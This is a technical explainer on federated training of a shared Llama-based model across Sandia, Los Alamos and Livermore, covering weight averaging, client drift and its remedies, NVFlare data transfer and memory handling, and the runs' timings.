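Each round ends with three versions of the model, each trained on a different laboratory's text, which the software must combine into one. For the larger models, Carlson says, the team uses federated averaging, which averages each weight separately. If a weight is 0.20 at Sandia, 0.26 at Los Alamos and 0.17 at Livermore, an equal average sets it to 0.21 at all three.

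McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on the photos and messages on people's phones without collecting them. Their server picks only a random fraction of the clients for each round, because adding more brought diminishing returns in their experiments. The laboratories have just three clients, which can all take part in every round.

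### The algorithm

The aim is the same as in pooled training, to find weights that predict all the text well. Suppose site k has n_k of the n training examples, and F_k(w) is the average loss on that site's text of a model with weights w. The average loss over all the text is then

F(w) = Σ p_k F_k(w), with p_k = n_k/n

No site can calculate F, because no site has all the text, but each can calculate its own F_k. One round has four steps:

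1. Every site starts from the same shared weights w.
2. Site k trains its copy by repeating w_k ← w_k − η∇F_k(w_k). The gradient ∇F_k gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and the step size η sets how far each correction goes. In practice, each step uses a small batch of text.
3. The software computes new shared weights, w ← Σ p_k w_k.
4. Every site receives the new weights and replaces its own.

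If each site takes only one step before averaging, the result is exactly what pooled training would give. The shares p_k add up to one, so the average of the w − η∇F_k(w) is w − η∇F(w), an ordinary step on all the data. McMahan and colleagues started from this identity and let each client take many steps before averaging, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The identity holds only for the first step, because after that the sites calculate their gradients at different weights.

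Averaging also requires the models to start from the same weights. Two networks can do the same task with their internal parts arranged differently, so averaging their weights may produce a model that does it badly. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed poorly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but did better on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones. The laboratories meet this condition because they all begin with the same Llama weights and return to a common set after every round.

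### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show what goes wrong in longer rounds. Let three sites have equal shares and the losses

F_k(w) = (a_k/2)(w − c_k)²

Here c_k is the best value of the weight for site k's text, and a_k sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Sites A and B have a = 1 and c = 0. Site C has a = 4 and c = 3, so its loss rises four times as steeply. The gradient of the average loss is 2w − 4, which is zero at the pooled optimum, w = 2.

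The weight starts at w = 0, and the step size is 0.1. At A and B the gradient is zero, so the weight stays at 0. At C the gradient is 4 × (0 − 3) = −12, so one step moves the weight to 1.2. The average of 0, 0 and 1.2 is 0.4. Gradient descent on the pooled data gives the same value, because its gradient is −4 and one step moves the weight by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

If each site now trains until its own loss stops falling, A and B finish at 0 and C finishes at 3. The average is 1, only halfway to the pooled optimum, because it counts all three endpoints equally even though C's loss is steeper. More rounds don't help, because each site returns to the same endpoint and the average is 1 again.

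Between these extremes, the result depends on the number of local steps. With the step size still at 0.1, the shared weight settles at these values after many rounds:

| Local steps per round | Final shared weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 2.83 |
| Until each site's loss stops falling | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this effect client drift. Each local model moves toward the optimum for its own data, so the average moves toward the mean of those optima instead of the optimum for all the data. They proved that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for each step, so the laboratories' steady participation does not remove it.

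Smaller steps reduce drift but slow the training. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps, the weight in the example would settle at 1.91 instead of 1.30. But each round closes only 18 percent of the remaining distance, compared with 77 percent before, and after eight rounds the weight has reached 1.50.

With the AdamW optimizer, averaging no longer matches pooled training exactly, even after one local step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, call AdamW the most widely used optimizer for language models, and the laboratories probably use it too, though Carlson doesn't say. AdamW divides each correction by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, so its first step is about the same length whether the gradient is large or small. In the example, AdamW would move site C's weight by 0.1 and leave the others at 0, for an average of 0.033. Pooled training with AdamW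 would move the weight by the full 0.1.

### Drift in language models

A model with billions of weights can often fit several kinds of text at once, while a model with one weight must compromise between its sites. Experiments have found that drift does less harm than the example suggests.

Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed DiLoCo, a variant of federated averaging, to train one model across distant data centres. They grouped web text by similarity into eight collections, gave one to each worker, and trained a model of 150 million weights with 500 steps per round. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The final perplexity was almost the same whether the text was grouped by similarity (15.02) or divided at random (15.08).

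In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) tested a setup closer to the laboratories' situation. They gave each of four clients text from a single source: scientific papers from arXiv, general web pages, Wikipedia or books. When every client took part in every round, training went much as it did with evenly mixed text. But they measured the result only on web pages. A test on general text can't measure how much the shared model has retained from a laboratory's own reports, which the laboratory would want to know.

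Douillard and colleagues suspected that larger models suffer less, because averaging seems to cause less interference when there are more weights. That would favour the laboratories' models with 8 and 70 billion weights over the one with 1 billion.

### How long a round should last

Short rounds limit drift but interrupt training more often to save, convert and send the weights. Carlson's runs had four exchanges per pass through the text. Sandia Lab News described only one, perhaps because the article used "epoch" to mean a round.

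Drift depends more on the number of training steps between exchanges than on the fraction of a pass through the data. Sandia's share of the public papers is 709 million tokens, so a round of a quarter pass covers about 177 million. Carlson gives no batch size for the federated runs. If each step processed eight passages of 8,192 tokens, a plausible setting for four GPUs, a round would take about 2,700 steps. Exchanging weights once per full pass would raise that to about 10,800.

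Both figures are above the range that others have tested. Douillard and colleagues tried rounds of 50 to 2,000 steps. Going from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by 2.9 percent, and rounds shorter than 500 steps brought little further benefit. Sani and colleagues used at most 512 steps. In an earlier paper, *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), the same group reported that larger models need less frequent exchanges, which is somewhat reassuring. A larger batch would reduce the number of steps. With the schedule and batch size unchanged, Sandia's own 150 million tokens would give fewer than 600 steps per round.

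Averaging has another drawback, which remains even if all the sites have identical text. Carlson says the federated and pooled runs used the same total number of training steps. If that total is the sum over the three sites, each site took a third of the steps. Averaging takes the mean of the three sites' weight changes, not their sum, so the shared model may end up closer to its starting point than a pooled model that takes all the steps in sequence.

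Douillard and colleagues' results show the size of this effect for eight workers. Training on the same amount of text in one long sequence of steps gave a perplexity of 14.72, against 15.02 for DiLoCo, but took eight times as long. Pooled training with batches eight times as large matched DiLoCo's speed but gave a worse perplexity of 15.30. Therefore, if Chandler's federated version performs slightly worse than the pooled one, drift is not the only possible cause.

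### When one laboratory has more text

The team divided the public papers evenly, so in those runs p_k is one third for every site. The laboratory documents are divided unevenly. Weighting each site by its amount of data, as McMahan and colleagues do, is meant to make every example count equally, as it would in pooled training. But a site's influence also depends on how many steps it takes.

Suppose Sandia has its 150 million tokens, Los Alamos has 300 million and Livermore has 50 million. The last two figures are invented, since Carlson doesn't give them. If each laboratory trains on a quarter of its text per round, Los Alamos takes six times as many steps as Livermore and moves its copy further. Weighting by data then multiplies the larger movement by a larger share, so the amount of text counts twice. The approximate influence of each laboratory on the shared model, for small steps and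 equal batch sizes, would be:

| Training per round | Averaging | Sandia | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction of the text | Weighted by data | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Same fraction of the text | Equal | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Same number of steps | Weighted by data | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Same number of steps | Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In this example, Livermore has 10 percent of the text but could have 2 percent of the influence. The double counting weakens in very long rounds, because by then each copy is close to its own optimum and further steps barely change it.

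Equal numbers of steps avoid the problem, but Livermore would go through its text 12 times while Los Alamos goes through its text twice, and a model trained on the same passages that often is more likely to memorize them. The team could also keep the passes equal and average the copies equally, which would give each laboratory about as much influence as it would have in pooled training.

A small site that supplies 10 percent of the text and gets a 10 percent share of the average may still find the shared model worse than a purely local one on subjects that only it writes about, because each average dilutes what its local training added. On subjects the laboratories have in common, the shared model is probably better, because it has learned from ten times as much text as the small site could supply. Giving that site a larger share would protect its speciality, but the model would then fit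 the larger laboratories' documents less well. The best balance depends on who will use the model. The laboratories could find it by testing each combined version on a held-back sample of documents at every site.

Douillard and colleagues found that weighting by data size helped when they had 64 collections of very different sizes. However, the 2026 paper *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* found a problem when it used hospital records to test models that predict which patients will die in hospital. When one client had most of the data, federated averaging reached its best result within 10 rounds and then got worse. The task is very different from language modelling, but the result is a reason to test after every round and keep the best version instead of the last.

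Carlson doesn't say how the team weights the laboratories' contributions. The runs on evenly divided papers can't show whether that weighting works for uneven data.

### Remedies for drift

One remedy changes each site's local training. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced FedProx, which adds a penalty to the local loss:

F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_shared‖²

The penalty grows as the local weights move away from the shared weights that the round started with, and μ sets its strength. In the one-weight example with μ = 4, sites that train to the end of each round settle at 1.67 instead of 1. Drift is smaller but still there. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from a client, which could help when a job at one laboratory stops halfway through a round.

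SCAFFOLD, a method by Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of every local step. Each site records its average gradient from the previous round, h_k, and the server averages these into h. The site then replaces its gradient g_k with g_k − h_k + h, in effect swapping its own usual gradient for the average across all sites. In the example, the shared weight can then settle only at 2, the pooled optimum. Every site has to store and exchange a second set of numbers as large as the model.

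After averaging, DiLoCo uses an outer optimizer that treats the average change over a round as if it were a gradient and applies momentum to it, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the next. Plain federated averaging is the special case with no momentum and a step size of one, and Douillard and colleagues found that it performed poorly in their tests. An outer optimizer can make training faster or smoother, but it doesn't change where training settles, so the bias caused by drift remains. In the example, sites that train to the end of each round would still settle at 1, because the average change there is zero.

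*Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct recent comparison for language models. It compares several methods with federated averaging, using small models trained with AdamW at four clients for 50 rounds of 64 to 256 steps. The table gives the average change in perplexity, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Same mixture of text at every client | A different kind of text at each client |
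|---|---|---|
| FedProx | −17.0% | −34.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | +4.0% | −19.4% |
| DiLoCo-style outer optimizer | +2.0% | +1.5% |

SCAFFOLD helped only when the clients' texts differed, as its theory predicts. FedProx also helped when every client had the same mixture, so part of its benefit must have come from restraining local training in general. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Piaseczny and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same validation scores they report, and FedProx has an extra setting to tune. They also started from random weights, whereas the laboratories start from a trained model and need to change it much less. Their models use the Mamba2 design instead of Llama's, so the results may apply more directly to Nemotron 3 Nano, the laboratories' newest base model, which NVIDIA built partly from Mamba2 layers.

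Other evidence is less favourable to SCAFFOLD and FedProx. In *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) tried to explain why SCAFFOLD seldom beats federated averaging in deep networks. In their image-recognition experiments, the gradients came to change so quickly as the weights moved that the previous round's values were a poor guide to the current ones. Longer rounds make this worse, because the weights move further between updates of the correction. At thousands of steps per round, SCAFFOLD would suit the laboratories poorly. In the hospital study, however, SCAFFOLD kept improving long after federated averaging had begun to decline, while FedProx did no better than federated averaging.

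Outer optimizers have the best results at large scale. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with pooled training on models of many sizes. With four copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 2.0 percent higher at 35 million weights but only 0.3 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, its loss at 2.4 billion weights was slightly lower than pooled training's. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, reported that a newer version matched pooled training at up to 9 billion weights. The newer version also worked for mixture-of-experts models, so averaging can work for a design like Nemotron's.

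Both projects, however, divided a common body of text among the workers. They show that training can be spread over distant computers, but not that it works when each site holds a different kind of data, as the laboratories do. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also covers only sites with the same kind of data and leaves differing data to future work.

Researchers also disagree about whether momentum is necessary. Sani and colleagues used federated averaging with small batches and a high learning rate, and matched DiLoCo's perplexity in about half the time on a model of 125 million weights. Choosing ordinary training settings carefully may matter as much as choosing the method. Momentum also needs time to build up, and the laboratories' runs had eight rounds, compared with 128 in Douillard and colleagues' main run.

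The public record does not show the trilabs using any of these remedies. Carlson names only federated averaging, and the Sandia Lab News article describes only the averaging of weights. Averaging was probably enough for public papers divided evenly. FedProx would be the easiest remedy to try for the laboratories' own documents, since it changes only the local loss and adds nothing to what the sites exchange.

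## How the model travels between the sites

Averaging the weights takes little computing, but moving them between laboratories is difficult. The supercomputers are behind separate firewalls, and their operators set them up to run jobs for local users, not to exchange hundreds of gigabytes with other sites partway through a run. Carlson's slides show the team's chosen layout and list the problems it ran into.

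### One round through the system

Sandia runs the NVFlare server. Each cluster has an NVFlare client on a login node, a shared computer where users sign in, prepare files and submit work. Torchtitan runs on the compute nodes, which contain the GPUs.

The client must run throughout the training, which can take more than a day, and it needs a connection to another laboratory. A login node allows both, whereas on most supercomputers a job gets compute nodes only for a limited time, and those nodes have little or no access to outside networks.

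Each client reaches the server through an SSH tunnel. SSH is the standard program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. It can also open a port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) on the user's own machine and forward whatever arrives there to the other end. The NVFlare client at Livermore can therefore connect to an address on its own login node, and SSH carries the traffic to Sandia.

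The team starts the tunnels from the client side, so Los Alamos and Livermore only need to allow outgoing SSH connections, and only Sandia has to accept incoming ones. British hospitals have a similar constraint. NVIDIA lists a talk on a hospital platform that uses NVFlare with only outgoing connections to comply with the health service's firewall rules.

In each round, the client receives the shared weights and passes them to a script. The script converts them to Torchtitan's format and submits a training job to the cluster's scheduler (SLURM or Flux, depending on the machine), which decides when each job runs. The job waits for free compute nodes. When Torchtitan has finished, the script converts the result back and the client returns it to the server.

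Carlson's diagram shows the programs and connections but not what the script does. The order of steps here follows the example script in NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*. The conversion steps are an inference from the problems Carlson reports with them.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory used a different route when they connected four Department of Energy machines, as described in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their tool for starting remote jobs could carry only 10 megabytes, so they sent the weights separately, through computers that the centres reserve for moving files. The trilabs' layout has fewer parts, but it puts the weights on login nodes, which have limited memory and are shared with other users.

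### The size of one copy

Carlson writes that one copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes "~130GB (float32)", but that size fits 16-bit weights, the precision at which Meta published Llama. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes 140 gigabytes, which is 130 gibibytes, a slightly larger unit that computers often label "GB". At 32 bits it would take 280 gigabytes. The "float32" label may come from NVFlare's older default of sending every weight at 32 bits.

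In each round, each of the three clients downloads one copy of the model and uploads another, so 840 gigabytes pass through the server at 16 bits per parameter. A third of this goes to and from Sandia's own client, and the other 560 gigabytes travel between laboratories. The table is based on the assumptions that the two distant laboratories share one connection into Sandia and that the software uses the connection's full capacity.

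| Model and precision | One copy | Time to send one copy at 1 / 10 Gbit/s | Traffic between laboratories per round | Transfer time per round at 1 / 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 16 bits | 16 GB | 2.1 min / 13 s | 64 GB | 8.5 min / 51 s |
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 min / 1.9 min | 560 GB | 75 min / 7.5 min |
| 70 billion weights, 32 bits | 280 GB | 37 min / 3.7 min | 1,120 GB | 149 min / 15 min |

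The largest model at 16 bits would take about ten hours to transfer over eight rounds at 1 gigabit per second, or one hour at 10 gigabits per second. The laboratories have not published their connection speeds. Two of the three machines in the measured runs were at Sandia, so probably only half the data shown in the table traveled between laboratories.

Real transfers can be much slower than calculated. NVIDIA's *Large Models* describes a test with a 128-gigabyte model, a server in the western United States and two clients in commercial data centres. Sending the model to or from the nearer client took 2,000 to 2,300 seconds, at about half a gigabit per second. For the client in India, it took more than three hours each way. Li and colleagues found that large files moved faster than small ones, because setting up the connection took a smaller share of the transfer time. Even so, their fastest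 and slowest sites differed by nearly 200 megabytes per second for a model with 13 billion weights. An SSH tunnel may slow the traffic further, since SSH usually encrypts each connection on a single processor core.

The slides describe moving whole models, and continued pretraining normally adjusts every weight. The laboratories could avoid most of this traffic by training and exchanging only adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

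### Where the averaging happens

The team tried two arrangements. In the first, the Sandia server collects the weights, averages them and sends out the result. In the second, called swarm learning, a randomly chosen client does this and the server only coordinates. Carlson calls the first arrangement "federated averaging", but swarm learning can average the weights the same way.

NVIDIA's *Client Controlled Workflows* explains how a swarm round works. The software picks one client at random as the aggregator. All the clients train, then send their weights to the aggregator, which averages them, picks the next aggregator and sends out the new model. The server receives status reports but no weights, and stops the job if a client fails or gets stuck.

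NVIDIA designed its swarm learning for groups that don't trust whoever runs the server. The trilabs have less need of it because their server belongs to one of the participants and their memorandum already allows them to share weights. Swarm learning would also let each laboratory see the others' individual weights when its turn came to average them.

Swarm learning does not reduce traffic either. The aggregator receives one copy from each of the other two laboratories and sends one back to each, which again totals 560 gigabytes for the largest model. If the tunnels lead only to Sandia, as the layout suggests, a copy going from Livermore to Los Alamos would have to pass through Sandia, adding to the total.

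Memory was the deciding factor. In NVIDIA's test with a 128-gigabyte model, the server needed memory for about two copies of the model per client, one to hold the model and one as working space. With two clients, its memory use sometimes reached 700 gigabytes or more. At the same rate, a server averaging three 140-gigabyte models would need about 840 gigabytes. An ordinary client briefly needed memory for three copies, which would be 420 gigabytes for the largest model.

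With a central server, the team needs only one machine with enough memory for averaging. In swarm learning, any client may become the aggregator, so all three login nodes need that much memory available while other people are using them. Carlson reports using the central server for the larger models for this reason.

Better software can narrow the difference. An aggregator can add each set of weights to a running total as the set arrives, so it needs space for only the total and one incoming set instead of all three sets. By default, NVFlare now also lets only one client at a time submit its weights to a swarm aggregator. This may be the change Carlson credits with reducing congestion in swarm jobs.

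Swarm learning's default settings would also suit the laboratories badly. The aggregator needs weights from only one client before it can average, and it then waits ten seconds for the others. If Livermore's job were still in the queue, the round could finish without its weights. For three clients, NVIDIA suggests requiring two sets of weights and waiting a few minutes. The laboratories would have to require all three sets if they wanted every round to draw on text from every laboratory.

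### Changes to NVFlare

Early in the project, NVFlare had trouble handling models of this size. Carlson lists several features that helped and credits direct work with NVIDIA, Flower and Argonne for much of the improvement in memory use.

Message quantization shrinks messages by storing each weight in fewer bits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs*, explain that NVFlare converts the weights just before sending and restores the original format on arrival, so training and averaging still use the higher precision. For Llama 3.2 1B, the message shrank from 5.7 gigabytes at 32 bits to 25 percent of that size at 8 bits and 14 percent at 4 bits. At the same percentages, a message for the largest model would be about 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 39 gigabytes at 4 bits.

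Converting the weights back to their original format does not recover the lost detail. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format Meta used for Llama, values near 0.2 are about 0.001 apart. If local training moves a weight from 0.2000 to 0.2003, both values round to the same number and the change is lost. With 8 or 4 bits, larger changes can be lost too. Sending only the change in each weight since the start of the round would preserve more detail, because the changes cover a much smaller range.

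Xu and colleagues found that training loss with quantized messages stayed close to that of ordinary training, even at 4 bits. They tested only one client, using a model with 1 billion weights, and acknowledge that they did not test several clients with different kinds of data. Carlson does not say what precision the laboratories used.

PyTorch stores a model's weights in tables of numbers called tensors. According to NVIDIA's *What's New*, NVFlare previously converted tensors to another format, NumPy, for all traffic between server and clients. Since version 2.6.0, native tensor transfer lets it send them directly at their original precision. For a model stored at 16 bits, this halves the message size compared with the old 32-bit default and avoids a converted copy in memory.

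Streaming reduces the memory needed for sending. NVFlare already sent large models in one-megabyte pieces, but it first prepared a complete second copy. NVIDIA's *Efficient Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs* gives the example of a 140-gigabyte model that needed 280 gigabytes of memory to load and send. Container streaming prepares one table of weights at a time, which reduces the total to 141 gigabytes. File streaming reads small pieces from disk, so the sender doesn't have to load the model at all.

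NVIDIA measured all three methods by sending a 1-billion-weight model once:

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at once | 42.4 GB | 47 s |
| Container streaming | 23.3 GB | 50 s |
| File streaming | 19.2 GB | 170 s |

The test simulated the server and the client locally, which may explain why even file streaming used more than three times the size of the model. File streaming was also slow. If its time grew in proportion to model size, sending one copy of the 70-billion-weight model would take over an hour, and the disk would slow the transfer more than a 1-gigabit connection would. Container streaming gave most of the memory saving and took almost no extra time, but file streaming is the method on Carlson's list. Saving memory may matter more than an extra hour on a crowded login node.

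Later versions also let each recipient control its own download. NVIDIA's *Extra Features in v2.7.0* explains that when a sender pushes one file to several recipients, they must all process the same pieces at the same time, and one failure stops the transfer for everyone. In the newer method, each recipient gets a reference number and uses it to fetch the pieces at its own pace. A broken tunnel at Los Alamos would no longer interrupt a download at Livermore.

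Version 2.7.2 reduced memory use by a larger amount. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* reports that in a test with a 5-gigabyte model and four clients, peak memory fell by 60 to 75 percent on the server and by 70 to 82 percent on the clients. Before this version, large jobs that trained in a separate process, as Torchtitan does, ran out of memory after a few rounds. Version 2.8.0 can also store the incoming weights on disk while it averages them. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* reports that server memory use then barely rises as clients are added.

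Carlson doesn't say which versions the laboratories ran, but writes that memory "is no longer a bottleneck". The largest model's federated run is still unfinished, so that judgement may rest partly on incomplete runs.

Version 2.7.2 also fixed a serious security flaw in how NVFlare unpacked messages, which gives the laboratories another reason to update. According to NVIDIA, the flaw allowed any authenticated participant to run arbitrary code on the server that averages the weights. In the trilabs' layout, an intruder who had taken over the client at one laboratory could have used the flaw to attack the server at Sandia.

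### NVFlare, Flower and APPFL

Besides NVFlare, the team evaluated two open-source frameworks, Flower and APPFL. Flower comes from the company of the same name, which used its Photon system to train language models across distant sites (Flower, 2025). Sani and colleagues tested Photon. APPFL comes from Argonne, and Li and colleagues used it for their four-machine project.

Carlson reports that Flower, APPFL and NVFlare all initially had trouble with the size of language models, and that their developers responded quickly. Communication in Flower and APPFL was still "somewhat slow". NVFlare became the "main workhorse" for the project's training, though the evaluation was still going on.

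Carlson gives no timings, so the slowness is the team's experience, not a benchmark result. APPFL completed eight rounds of training for a 7-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 GPUs when its weights travelled through dedicated file-transfer computers. If the trilabs sent APPFL's traffic through SSH tunnels instead, the tunnels may have caused some of the slowness.

The choice need not be permanent. NVFlare can run programs written for Flower without changes to their code.

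### Lockstep communication and restarts

The way these frameworks communicate is harder to fix than memory problems. The frameworks require the server and clients to stay in contact throughout the run, although Carlson notes that both are idle for most of it. During a round, the compute nodes do the main work while the client on the login node waits.

A dropped connection can therefore end a run even if no site needed it at the time. In swarm learning, NVFlare by default aborts a job if a client sends no status report for 90 seconds, so restarting a login node or losing a tunnel for two minutes could end a run while all three clusters were training normally. Another default aborts the job after an hour without progress, and NVIDIA recommends two hours or more for large models. The laboratories' rounds could last longer than that, especially if a job had to wait in a queue. The laboratories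 can raise these limits, but NVFlare has more than 100 timeout settings, and a timeout that is too long leaves expensive computers waiting for a site that has failed.

Newer versions can continue when a client is missing. NVIDIA gives the example of a job that proceeds with 142 of 144 clients. This feature is less useful with three laboratories, because losing one removes all the text that only that laboratory has.

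Carlson suggests asynchronous communication or looser synchronization. In one asynchronous method, FedAsync, the server updates the shared model whenever any client finishes. Li and colleagues compared four methods over the same 17,000 seconds, and FedAsync gave the worst result. The best was FedCompass, which adjusts each site's number of training steps to the speed of its computer. Its final loss was 4.5 percent lower than that of ordinary federated averaging, which came second even though it had to wait for the slowest machine.

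Asynchronous methods also give faster sites more influence. With FedBuff, which averages updates in batches, one machine completed 17 of the 40 local training rounds and another only five. Under such a method, the trilabs' model would learn most from whichever laboratory had the shortest queue, even if another laboratory's documents mattered more.

A simpler change would let each client fetch the weights, disconnect, train for as long as it needed and reconnect to send its result. The server would still wait for all three results before averaging them. This would not reduce model quality, and a short network failure would only delay a result. It would not help if a training job crashed on the compute nodes.

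Such crashes become more likely as models grow, because training needs more processors for longer. Even moderate failure rates add up across sites. Suppose each laboratory has a 95 percent chance of completing a round without a failure, independently of the others. The chance that all three complete eight rounds is 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. The team would need to run an average of 17 rounds to finish if it had to start over after every failure, but 9.3 if it could restart from the last completed round.

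Carlson therefore wants the frameworks to keep a persistent record of the whole run. Each laboratory can already save its own training state, but a reliable restart also requires the latest shared weights, the round number, each site's position in its text, and a list of the clients that have delivered results. These records must match. If Sandia resumed from round five and Livermore from round six, the average would combine copies that had started from different weights.

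The server needs the same protection, because all three laboratories depend on it. NVFlare used to include code for a standby server, but NVIDIA removed that code in version 2.8.0. If the machine at Sandia fails, someone has to restart the server there before the next round can begin.

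## What the training runs measured

The laboratories have published how long some of their training runs took, but not how good the resulting models are. Carlson gives eight of Watkins's timings, all for runs on the public papers.

Watkins compared three kinds of run, each with two passes through its text. The pooled run used all the papers on one machine. The Sandia-only run used Sandia's third of the papers. The federated run used all three thirds, one at each client, over eight rounds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the times.

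| Model | Processors | Pooled | Sandia's third only | Federated | Speed-up over pooled | Extra time over Sandia's third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 4 MI300A | 20 h | 7 h | 11 h | 1.8 times | 4 h (57%) |
| 8 billion weights | 4 H100 | 45 h | 15 h | 28 h | 1.6 times | 13 h (87%) |
| 70 billion weights | 64 MI300A | 38 h | 12 h | in progress | – | – |

The federated runs had the same total number of training steps as the pooled ones, so three clients working at once could at best have cut the time to a third. Carlson gives times in whole hours, so the ratios for the smallest model are rough, and its extra time could be anywhere from 40 to 77 percent. The largest model finished sooner than the 8-billion-weight one only because it had 16 times as many processors. Its pooled run used about 2,400 processor-hours, compared with 180 for the 8-billion-weight model.

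The speed-up also depends on extra hardware. If each client had four processors, as the table suggests, the federated runs used twelve and the pooled runs four. In Watkins's other tests, Torchtitan's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, so pooled training of the 8-billion-weight model on twelve would probably take about 15 hours. Federated training took 28, nearly twice as long. The laboratories can't pool their own documents, however, so they have to accept the longer training time to learn from three collections instead of one.

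The largest model's federated run was still unfinished in August 2026. A month later, Kotevska and colleagues listed that model among those the team had trained on the public papers, but gave no time for a federated run.

### Where the extra hours went

Carlson notes that the federated times can include waiting in the queue for processors, but doesn't say how much. The extra time averages about 30 minutes per round over eight rounds for the smallest model and 98 minutes for the 8-billion-weight one.

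The network can explain only a little of this. At 16 bits per weight, all the transfers between laboratories for the 8-billion-weight model would take just over an hour on a 1-gigabit connection. They would take 13 hours only if the connection ran at under 90 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Reading the weights from disk in small pieces, as the laboratories' software can do to save memory, might add two hours.

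Queueing could account for most of the rest. The server can't average until the last client has finished, so only the longest of the three waits matters in each round. Suppose the waits are independent, follow an exponential distribution (many short waits and a few long ones), and average m minutes at every site. The longest of three then averages

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 1.83m

An average wait of 53 minutes at each site would explain all the extra time for the 8-billion-parameter model, and an average wait of 16 minutes would explain it for the smallest model. Both waits are plausible on a busy machine.

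The runs also used different machines. Watkins used H100s for the pooled and Sandia-only runs of the 8-billion-weight model, while the federated runs used H100s on Hops and MI300As on El Dorado and RZAdams. The two chips trained this model at about the same speed, but jobs on the MI300As often timed out, and when a job restarts at one site, the other two have to wait.

Even without federation, the pooled run of the largest model took 38 hours, when it should have taken 27 to 29 at the speed Watkins measured on 64 MI300As. Saving checkpoints, restarting after timeouts or using different settings could each explain the difference.

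Based on these figures, the unfinished run would take roughly 17 to 26 hours if Hops is again one of the clients, not counting queueing or restarts. Sandia's third of the papers took 12 hours on MI300As, but it would take about 16 hours on 64 H100s at the speed Watkins measured, and the other two clients would have to wait for Hops. Transfers would add between one and ten hours, depending on the connection. Each site would also need 16 nodes at once instead of one, and larger jobs usually wait longer in the queue.

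### Los Alamos's part in the timed runs

Two of the three machines in the timed runs were at Sandia and none was at Los Alamos, so the weights crossed only one boundary between laboratories. The times therefore don't show what delays a Los Alamos firewall, queue or network connection would add.

This does not show what part Los Alamos played in the rest of the project. Kotevska and colleagues thank two people at Los Alamos, Scott Pakin for helping to develop the trilab model and Daniel O'Malley for guidance. In the later training on proprietary data, a Sandia machine could not easily have stood in for one at Los Alamos.

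### The missing quality scores

The team chose the public papers partly so that it could compare the federated model with a pooled one, but Carlson's slides don't compare the quality of the two. The Sandia Lab News article mentions a test of the final model's output but gives no scores. In September 2026, Kotevska and colleagues reported only training speeds for the trilabs. The laboratories do not appear to have published the scores or Chandler's size.

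The team already has most of what it needs for the comparison, since it trained pooled, Sandia-only and federated versions of two models. It could measure the loss of each version, and of the original Llama, on papers that none of the models was trained on. If the federated model's loss were close to the pooled model's, averaging the weights would have done little harm to performance. If it were no lower than the Sandia-only model's, exchanging weights would have brought no improvement.

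Even good scores would do little to answer the second of these questions. Because the papers were divided evenly, a model trained on Sandia's third may do almost as well as one trained on all of them. The benefit of sharing should be larger for the laboratories' own documents.

Outside researchers could also run the test, because the papers, the Llama weights and the software are public, and Kotevska and colleagues point to a repository of launch scripts. They estimate that repeating the unclassified part would take about four hours of computing, but that would reproduce only the speed measurements. The full comparison would take days but need only a modest number of processors.

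### Argonne's four supercomputers

Li and colleagues at Argonne have published training results for their four-machine system, which used Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on 3.3 million chemistry questions with answers, and gave each machine a different kind of task.

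For the largest run, the researchers reserved 64 nodes on each of four machines for the same period. One node on Polaris failed, which left 1,788 GPUs. They set the number of training steps on each machine so that all four would finish a round in about 40 minutes, then combined the weights by federated averaging. Over eight rounds, the shared model's loss on a test covering all the tasks fell from 1.39 to 0.37. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, fell from about 4 to 1.5.

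A loss that low would be highly unusual for ordinary prose, but chemistry answers are short and follow strict formats. Part of the drop probably came from the model learning what an answer should look like. The model can make fewer quick gains of this kind on the laboratories' reports, so a similar drop is unlikely there.

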